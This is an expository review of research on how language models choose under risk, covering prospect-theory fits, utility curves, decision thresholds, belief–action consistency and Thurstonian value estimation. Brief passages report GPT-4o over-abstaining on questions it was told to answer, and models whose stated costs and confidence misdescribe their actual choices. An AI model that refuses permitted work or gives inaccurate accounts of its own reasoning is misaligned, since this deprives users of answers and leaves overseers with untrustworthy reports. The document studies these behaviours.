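Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known alternative to expected utility. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give probabilities a distorted weight. Ge and colleagues' main version values a gain of x at x^σ, treats losses symmetrically, and replaces each probability p with

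w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the chooser weighs probabilities at their stated values. If γ is somewhat below 1, the chooser gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Two more parameters measure how decisively the chooser acts on gains and on losses.

For GPT-5.1, the best fit was σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, and it reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly. Yet a chooser with those parameters would show the Allais pattern. If 100 dollars has a value of 1, 96 dollars has a value of 0.965. When every prize gets its own weight, as in the 1979 theory, the high-chance gamble has a value of 0.942, so the fitted chooser takes the sure 96. In the low-chance question, the 33% chance of 100 has a value of 0.350 and the 34% chance of 96 has a value of 0.346, so it switches to the riskier option. A chooser who maximises expected value takes the riskier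 option both times. On the three pairs that GPT-5.1 faced, the two choosers make the same choices, so the close fit gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

The fits to people have the same weakness. One version of prospect theory gave σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.79, which are fairly close to neutral, while another gave 0.04 and 0.13, which are extreme, yet both fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour, not as a mechanism. With only six described problems and four parameters, the fits probably can't support a stronger claim.

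Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used randomly generated lotteries, which are harder to fit well. They tried linear, power and quadratic utility, several standard curves from finance, prospect theory, and curves that are risk-averse in some ranges and risk-seeking in others. They checked how many new choices the best curve predicted, compared with the roughly half that guessing would get right.

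| Model | Training | Best-fitting family | New choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Epstein–Zin | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructions | Epstein–Zin | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pretraining only | CRRA | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instructions | CRRA | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Epstein–Zin | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | SAHA | 60% |

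Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the chooser gives up the same percentage of expected value to avoid the risk, whether the gamble is over ten dollars or ten million. The Epstein–Zin formula combines all the outcomes of a lottery at once, so it doesn't produce a curve of utility against money.

Only the instruction-tuned models appear to be reasonably good expected-utility maximisers, and we learn very little about a model from a curve that predicts 60% of its choices. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for interpreting such curves without checking the fit. The reasoning model's poor result seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, but the model was small, and Wang and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often got stuck before giving a final answer.

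They also tried to change the models' attitudes to risk. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, prompts with a bold or cautious tone moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a score of 26 to 42 or 15. Prompting did not give the researchers precise control, however. When they showed models up to 40 choices made by a chooser with a particular utility function, the models did not get better at matching that chooser's other choices. Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the same Llama model matched 92% of new choices by a chooser with logarithmic utility. Knowing the true function would have given 94%, since the target's choices included some noise. On a questionnaire about risk in several areas of life, training a model to seek risk in lotteries mostly changed its answers about money, and much less those about health, ethics or recreation.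 A developer can thus train a model to fit a chosen utility function on lotteries without giving it a general attitude to risk. (Changing the attitude through a model's internal activations would instead bear on causal role.)

### A utility curve from the model's own confidence

In all these experiments, the researcher supplied the probabilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) instead used probabilities that the model estimated itself. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of Python code. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it gained one dollar if the code worked and lost one dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that half were within the model's ability, and ran 512 series per model.

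A chooser who maximises expected profit accepts whenever the probability of success is above 50%. A risk-averse chooser has a higher decision threshold, the probability above which accepting is better than declining. Barkan and colleagues estimated a threshold p for each level of accumulated profit w. At the threshold, the chooser is indifferent, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

They set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then worked out the rest of the curve one dollar at a time. The equation implies that the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times the last one. If the threshold p is always 80%, each dollar is worth a quarter of the one before, and the utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 dollars are 0, 1, 1.25 and about 1.31.

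Barkan and colleagues present two findings as signs of rationality: the thresholds predicted nearly all decisions, and every model's utility rose with profit. The method guarantees the second finding, because (1 − p)/p is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1. The first could have failed, but a model that accepts almost everything would easily produce that result.

The curves showed risk aversion in every model, but it seems doubtful that they measure how much the model values a dollar. With a constant 80% threshold, no amount of profit has a utility above 1.34, while losing one dollar has a utility of −4. A model with these utilities would refuse a coin flip between losing a dollar and winning a billion. The prompt is a simpler explanation. Its instructions were to maximise profit, but also to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". A model that follows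 the second instruction will have a high threshold whatever its utilities. The models were also overconfident, so they could lose money even when their decisions matched their stated probabilities. This problem becomes more serious in realistic tasks.

### Do attitudes to risk carry over?

Some researchers report that models share people's biases, others that each model has a stable attitude to risk, and others that this attitude depends on the topic. The experiments differ enough that these findings could all be true.

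In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 a choice between a safe, a middling and a risky option in various stories. In a story about a championship match, the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level, much as prospect theory predicts. In a story about changing career, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option more often when facing a loss. In a story about a merger, there was little effect. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, without a story, the prospect-theory pattern disappeared.

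All three of Payne's options had the same expected value, so calculating it would not have given a model a reason to prefer one, and the story could have influenced its choice. The match is also an imperfect test of framing, because being 15 points behind is a different situation from being level, and a coach who cares only about winning may sensibly gamble when behind. Susceptibility to framing varies widely between model families, according to *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 82 models.

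*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) reported stable risk attitudes across three very different tasks: steering a drone, assigning priority to patients and investing money. Six models rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100 and then acted. The researchers fitted a curve relating each model's danger ratings to its actions, and used the area under the curve to rank the models from cautious to bold. Five of the six stayed in the same order relative to one another in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

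The ranking of models by boldness can stay the same across domains even if every model's attitude to risk changes a lot. Suppose one model values a 50% chance of 100 at 45 in finance and 30 in medicine, and another values it at 40 and 25. The first is bolder in both, but nobody could predict either model's medical choices from its financial ones alone. Sun and colleagues found that the models' decision thresholds varied between tasks, and so did how sharply each model reacted to rising danger. Their experiment used the models' own danger ratings instead of stated probabilities, so it can't test whether the models follow expected utility theory.

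Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found similar stability in poker. Playing against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the most cautious models entered 18% to 23%. Most models kept their style of play against mixed opponents, and most played fewer hands as the compulsory bets rose. But a player may enter many hands because it overrates its cards, so these figures reflect beliefs as well as attitudes to risk.

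The most detailed evidence that results depend on which model is tested came in November 2026 from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents, the sure amount a model finds exactly as good as a gamble. For a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, a risk-neutral chooser scores about 9.5 on their scale of whole tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 9.29 and GPT-5.6 9.49. The certainty equivalents of three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question in dozens of ways or swapped the options. Claude Opus 5's was much less steady, shifting by 0.95 tokens when they swapped the options and by 1.46 when they showed the sure amounts together instead of one at a time.

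Larger changes to the task affected more models. When the expected value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash increased their discount for risk from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol increased its discount from zero to about 8%. At every scale, square-root utility implies a discount of 6.7% on these gambles, and logarithmic utility implies 13.4%. Five of nine models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3, for example, valued the 20-token gamble at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a human.

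Expected utility theory allows these larger shifts. A utility function can become more risk-averse as amounts grow, and tokens for a person are a different outcome from tokens for a model. The theory does rule out a change of choice when only the wording or order changes. By that standard, several 2026 models do very well on bare gambles. But Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50–50 gambles, which can't separate distorted probabilities from a curved utility function, so their results don't settle the Allais question either.

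### Calculating expected value and choosing by it

A model may depart from expected value because it can't calculate it, or because it calculates it but chooses on other grounds. Mikaelson and colleagues found signs of both. Early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason in writing and see all the guaranteed amounts together, which suggests that the other formats made the calculation harder.

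In realistic stories, however, arithmetic errors rarely explained choices that went against expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and used two other models to classify 13,538 written answers in which the choice went against expected value. For all but three models, at least 93% of these answers included an expected value, and the figure was rarely wrong. Older models calculated expected value but then chose on the basis of the story. In six of the seven families, the newer model went against expected value less often. Among answers that did follow expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Payne likewise found little connection between how often models calculated expected value and how strongly framing affected them.

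This makes it unlikely that newer models choose by expected value only because they are better at arithmetic. They seem disposed to apply the calculation, although a written explanation may not reveal what produced the choice. Claude Opus 5 is an exception among the newer models. Acting as manager of a teachers' pension fund, it acknowledged that the riskier investment had the higher expected return but chose the safer one, because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. This reasoning is consistent with maximising expected utility.

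In another story, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a 50–50 gamble between making 80 and making 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake". Mikaelson and colleagues' measure treats more autonomy as better, so it scores this choice as strongly risk-averse. If Opus 5 is indifferent to autonomy or prefers less of it, the choice may have nothing to do with risk.

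## Whether beliefs, payoffs and actions fit together

In the gambles above, the prompt stated the odds. In most real decisions, the chooser has to estimate them first, as a doctor does before ordering a test. A language model may estimate the odds badly, weigh the consequences of a mistake incorrectly, or choose an action that has little to do with its estimate. Researchers can look for the last two problems, even if they don't know the right estimate, by asking a model for both a probability and a decision about the same case.

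### The decision threshold

Suppose that the chooser can act or hold back, and that acting is right only if some event is true. Acting when the event is false is a false alarm, with cost F. Holding back when it is true is a miss, with cost M. If the event has probability p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of holding back is p × M. The two are equal at the decision threshold

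p* = F / (F + M)

Above p*, acting has the lower expected cost. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a version of this rule for medical treatment in 1980.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a college deciding whether to offer support to a student who has failed every course in two semesters. Offering support that the student doesn't need costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is 80 with an offer of support and 200 without one. If the chance is 5%, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so the college should not offer support.

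Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 1 and 10 give the same threshold as costs of 10 and 100. The formula assumes that the costs measure how bad each mistake is for the chooser. If they are sums of money, a risk-averse chooser may have a different threshold.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number per case could predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case. They studied nine models in three domains with 500 cases each. In one domain, the model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to recommend screening for chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden werewolves, and decides whether to vote a player out. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment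 and judges which of two conditions will produce the higher average outcome.

The model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, either as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One gave no guidance on when to act, and the other 12 stated a threshold, the costs of the two errors, or the terms of a bet.

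Smolin and Wilder suppose that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and that all 16 answers depend on z plus independent noise. The reported probability equals z on average. For each kind of decision, the chance of acting is

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (logit(z) − logit(t))))

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), t is the belief at which the model acts half the time, and β measures how sharply it switches. Take t = 0.20 and β = 3. A model with a belief of 0.15 then acts 26% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.40 acts 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief can never make acting less likely. Without restrictions of this kind the exercise would be empty, because one real number can encode any set of answers.

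They estimated the curves on some cases and made predictions for others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order (0.5 is guessing), and R², the share of the variation explained. The most capable models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60% to 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

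Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict kinds of decisions they had left out of the fitting. They used one curve for all the instructed decisions and set t according to the instruction in the prompt. They fitted the curve to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and also held out an instruction and a domain together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so a description with very few adjustable parameters passes a demanding prediction test. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

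### Different instructions that require the same act

The instructed decisions came in matched sets. To a risk-neutral chooser, all three instructions in each row of this table mean the same thing:

| Act if the probability is at least | A miss costs, in false alarms | Bet: points won if the event is true, against 1 lost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
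| 5% | 19 | 19 |

Under the instructions in the first row, the model should recommend screening for a patient with a 40% chance of kidney disease, because 40% is above the 33.3% threshold. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.6 with screening and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 without it. The model should also accept the bet, which has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At a 25% chance, all three answers reverse.

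Smolin and Wilder show the thresholds that three of the models used. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely, and its thresholds hardly depended on the wording. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed them less closely, and weaker models had systematically different thresholds for instructions that should have been equivalent. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act when given the equivalent threshold or costs, which risk aversion could justify, as the paper points out. In Smolin and Wilder's view, even a weak model can have something like a degree of belief, since its decisions still vary with z, but fail to convert it correctly into a probability or an instructed choice.

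However, none of these instructions treats a false alarm as worse than a miss. In those that state costs or a bet, a larger number always means that the model should act more readily, so a model that became more likely to act whenever it saw a large number would also move in the right direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions. It gave four older open models the records of 768 patients, asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low, and made either misses or false alarms up to 20 times as costly as the other error. Raising the cost of a miss should make "high" more likely, and raising the cost of a false alarm should make it less likely.

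Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B with the original wording passed, and both models failed with two paraphrases. In most of the other combinations, the model's answers shifted in the same direction whichever cost grew, so the model was apparently reacting to the number rather than to what the number measured. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so newer models that reason first may well do better. The question was also poorly suited to this test, because "high risk" can describe the patient, and the costs of an error shouldn't affect that description.

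### Beliefs that form during a conversation

A model's belief about a case can depend on what it happens to write while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about how likely an event was, without asking for a number. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five separate times after each. On average, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. That share doesn't measure the size of the variation, which could be a spread of four points or forty.

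The reasoning also affected decisions. Smolin and Wilder had the models answer all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. They could generally predict an answer better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. But the latter usually still had some predictive value, so different conversations with one model tend to start from similar beliefs. (Whether the model or the conversation is what has the belief is a separate, philosophical question.)

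Reasoning can also bring actions into line with beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small maze to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activations, and the value it placed on each position from its moves. The belief–action gap is the value the model loses by not making the best move given those beliefs. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned, even though the estimated beliefs became less certain. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, with four moves to choose from. The measured gap therefore depends on a rather poor estimate of what the model was trying to do.

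### What one number can and cannot establish

If one number for each case predicts a model's answers well, then the answers rank the cases in a single order, and each decision has a fairly steady cutoff in that order. This consistency helps people predict what a model will do, and it counts against the view that a capable model improvises a new answer for every wording. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting such models, but leave open whether the models really have beliefs.

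I think the number could still stand for something other than a probability, because in all 13 decisions the event counted in favour of acting. A general readiness to say yes about a particular patient would raise both the reported probability and the rate of acting. A researcher could distinguish this readiness from a probability by adding decisions in which a likely event is a reason not to act, such as whether the patient should donate a kidney. The inferred number may also be badly inaccurate, since the method tests only whether the answers agree with one another. And because the number is the researcher's estimate, the method can't establish that anything inside the model plays the same role.

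We also can't tell from one number about one event how a model's beliefs about different events fit together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break simple rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to one. Stronger models mostly obeyed the rules within one dialogue. One-off decisions also don't show how a model revises its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' changes of belief in repeated games with the changes Bayes's rule requires, and the match worsened as the games went on. For beliefs estimated from internal activations, the match fell to less than half its initial level by the tenth round of simple games.

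### Could a rational agent hold the stated belief?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, test a model's stated probability more strictly, by asking whether any rational agent with that belief could have made the model's choices. They assume nothing about the agent's utilities and allow for some randomness and distorted weighting of probabilities. (Smolin and Wilder cite the paper under another title, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.)

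The first requirement is that, among cases with the same stated probability, the model's action should give no further information about the truth. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, but only 10 of the other 50 do, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability left out. The second requirement is that the model must not become less likely to diagnose the disease as its stated probability rises.

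Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement, but by very different amounts. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's action by between 0% and about 23%. In 12 combinations, some improvement remained after the researchers accounted for the patient's recorded symptoms and history. The models mostly met the second requirement. When they chose between yes and no, only Llama violated it, and only on the diabetes task. Violations were more common when the models could defer the diagnosis, though GPT-5 with high reasoning still had none.

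A rational agent could fail the first requirement. If it rounded 27% and 33% to 30% when stating its beliefs, its choices would still depend on the unrounded figures. A model would also fail if it reached slightly different beliefs when researchers asked for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, and the branching experiment suggests that this happens. Smolin and Wilder estimated each belief from all the answers together, and for highly capable models they found less than 5% of such leftover information, relative to how common the event was. Passing the test is also weak evidence of rationality because, as Yamin and colleagues note, an agent that acted at random and stated random probabilities would pass.

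Agreement between confidence and action also doesn't show which influences the other. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined models that could answer a question or abstain. In one test with Gemma 3, the decision to answer accounted for about 35% of the variation in a measure of confidence, while the answer's correctness accounted for 0.2%. The reported confidence may therefore have reflected the model's commitment to answering more than its estimate of whether it was right.

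### Costs inferred from choices

If the stated probability is a reasonable measure of belief, a researcher can work backwards from a model's decisions to the penalties that would justify them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), with the same four models and similar medical tasks. The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a miss 4 and a deferral 0.5. The expected penalty is then lowest if the model rules the disease out below a probability of 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50%, and defers in between. Given many probabilities and choices, the researcher can reverse this calculation and estimate the penalties.

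Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the best choice under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with its own probability added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
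| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The reported costs described the models' behaviour badly. For all the models, they made a miss worse, relative to a false alarm, than the models' choices implied. But the comparison favours the inferred costs, since the researchers fitted them to those choices. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferral reproduces that behaviour without revealing much about how they weigh the two errors.

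When the prompt specified costs, the models usually shifted their behavior in the direction those costs implied, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to shift by about the right amount, but it still shifted the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.

When prompts supplied a probability, the models began to act as if deferring had a higher cost. This result is the hardest to reconcile with an expected-utility description, in which beliefs and costs are separate inputs and a better probability should change only the beliefs. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model would gain from correct probabilities if its implied costs stayed the same, and these predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also allowed the implied costs to change.

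### Answering or abstaining

Models can be much less sensitive to stakes when the uncertain event is whether their own answer is right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions matched this rule, given its stated confidence. Applying the rule to its stated confidence afterwards would have cut its average loss, scaled by the penalty, from 0.54 to 0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no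 difference.

In other experiments, models responded more to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models abstained more as penalties grew, and chose better when the decision was posed alone or split into steps. It also cites a case in which GPT-4o was too cautious, abstaining on 47% of the questions when told to answer whenever it was at least 10% confident. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the confidence threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

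These results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder, who only asked models to make a decision about a patient, a player or an experiment. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were given a question, and training gives models a strong tendency to answer questions. A model may therefore apply a threshold well when the decision is the whole task but ignore it when the decision is part of another task.

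### Training a model to apply the threshold

The student example comes from the October 2026 training study by Yamin and colleagues, which used six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The researchers first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged the answers. They then presented the same evidence with costs attached, in one of eight framings such as an insurance purchase or a bet, and asked for a probability and a decision together.

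This design separates two kinds of failure. Suppose a model first estimates that the student has a 15% chance of dropping out. If it lowers the estimate to 5% after seeing the costs and does not act, its decision fits its new belief, but it had no good reason to change that belief. Yamin and colleagues call this belief distortion. If it keeps the estimate at 15% and still does not act, it has made a decision error, because the threshold for acting is 9.1%.

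Before training, the models had both problems. When they gave short answers without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. The larger models did barely better than the smaller ones. Seeing the costs also shifted the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random sampling would explain. Step-by-step reasoning cut decision errors to 5–8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but the smaller models still made many mistakes.

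Yamin and colleagues trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the decision that probability required, so the training taught consistency rather than better forecasting. When the models gave short answers, they all made fewer decision errors, and distortion fell to between 2 and 12 points. When they wrote out their reasoning, three of them made errors on fewer than 2% of problems in familiar framings.

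The models' skill at applying the costs and their skill at keeping the original probability carried over differently. They applied the costs almost as well in new subject areas as in familiar ones, but did worse in new framings. When training left out a whole class of framings, models giving short answers still made errors on 16% to 43% of problems. With written reasoning, three models did worse on such framings than they had before any training. New framings hardly affected how well the models kept the original probability, but new subject areas doubled or tripled the distortion. The models seem to have learned to recognise particular ways of presenting costs more than a general procedure for finding the costs in any description.

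In a further experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The model had to give a probability, identify which costs were missing and decline to decide. Declining is a sensible norm for a model that applies somebody else's costs, but expected utility theory doesn't require it, since a chooser could estimate the missing costs and decide anyway.

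Untrained models giving short answers correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. But the trained models still made decision errors on 12% to 27% of problems with complete information. Yamin and colleagues therefore used one trained model to check for missing costs and passed the complete problems to another trained only to decide. For five of the six base models, this combination was the most accurate system, handling 88% to 99% of all problems correctly.

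## Whether pairwise choices form one ranking

Choosing between bets, or between treating a patient and waiting, involves one kind of outcome, but a full utility function would also compare outcomes that have little in common, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fitted such a function to models' forced choices and concluded that large models have coherent values. Several later studies dispute this conclusion, mostly by asking the questions differently or by examining variation in the choices that the fitted function averages out.

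### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The researchers make the model choose between two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", which the prompt presents as observations about the state of the world. They ask ten times with the kayak as option A and ten times with it as option B. If the model picks lower poverty all ten times in one order and seven times in the other, its estimated probability of choosing lower poverty is 17/20, or 85%.

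A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of them. They begin with a random selection and fit provisional utilities. They then ask about pairs whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same method on another list of 500 items, with only 12,500 comparisons.

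The formula that turns the answers into utilities comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, an outcome's utility varies at random around a mean μ, with variance σ². The chooser draws a utility for each of the two outcomes and picks the higher. If the draws are independent and normally distributed, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose that x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose x about 17 times in 20. If both variances were 2, the same gap between the means would give Φ(0.5), or 69%.

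A computer searches for the means and variances that make the recorded answers most probable. As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the zero point and unit are arbitrary. Under the formula, the outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen, so the means form a single ranking. If the model's choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of means can match them all.

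### What the fitted utilities predict

Among the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. The rate depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. If a chooser answers once per pair, and the utility of each outcome is drawn anew for each comparison from a normal distribution with variance 0.5, three outcomes with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 form a cycle about 4% of the time. With means of 4, 2 and 0, the rate falls to about 0.05%. A list that contains both an asteroid impact and a kayak has many wide gaps, so a low rate of cycles is weak evidence that choices between nearly equal outcomes are consistent.

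The utilities also predicted a model's choices in pairs that the researchers had left out of the fitting. These predictions became steadily more accurate as models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad exam that the study uses to measure capability. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They are less stable across the settings in which people deploy models, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026).

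Mazeika and colleagues then tested the expected-utility property. They offered lotteries alongside ordinary outcomes, fitted a utility to each lottery, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's prizes. For example, if 100 dollars has a utility of 1.2 and nothing has −0.6, a 50–50 lottery between them should have a utility of 0.3. The average error shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates.

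The agreement is surprising because neither theory requires its scale to match the other's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance between two outcomes by the gambles a chooser would accept, whereas a Thurstonian model measures it by how consistently the chooser picks one over the other. If a chooser always takes 101 dollars over 100, the two sums would be far apart on the Thurstonian scale, even though the extra dollar hardly matters in a gamble. But a small average error may hide large errors on particular lotteries.

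In a related test, the researchers described 20 situations in which a starting state could lead to better or worse end states, each with a given probability. As models got larger, the utilities of the starting states increasingly reflected where those states were likely to lead. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the method's flexibility can't explain it.

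Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They infer that models "increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions", and conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense. The open questions don't establish that the utilities guide anything, however. A famous painting may come up most readily both in a forced choice and in a free answer, and the two would then agree without either depending on a utility. (The study also looked for utilities in the models' internal activations, which is evidence of another kind.)

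The most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives saved, and found the numbers at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a, which can turn a moderate tendency into a large number. Suppose that a is 0.3. A difference of 0.69 then gives a rate of ten to one. With variances of 0.5, a model with these utilities would choose the favoured country only about three times in four when the numbers of lives were equal. The prompt also matters, since an observation that ten people from one country were saved does not imply that anybody else died.

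### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues read a model's habit of answering "A" in both orders of the options as a sign of indifference, while *GYROval* describes a fixed preference for a letter or slot that varies by model. In the softmax, such a habit adds a fixed amount to the score of one answer.

The two explanations differ in what they imply about mild preferences. Suppose a model's scores favour x over y by one point, so that it would choose x 73% of the time if it had no habit of picking option A. If option A gets a bonus of four points, the model chooses x 99% of the time when x is option A and 5% when x is option B. The model still prefers x, even though its choices look like "always A" and it chooses x only 52% of the time on average across the two orders.

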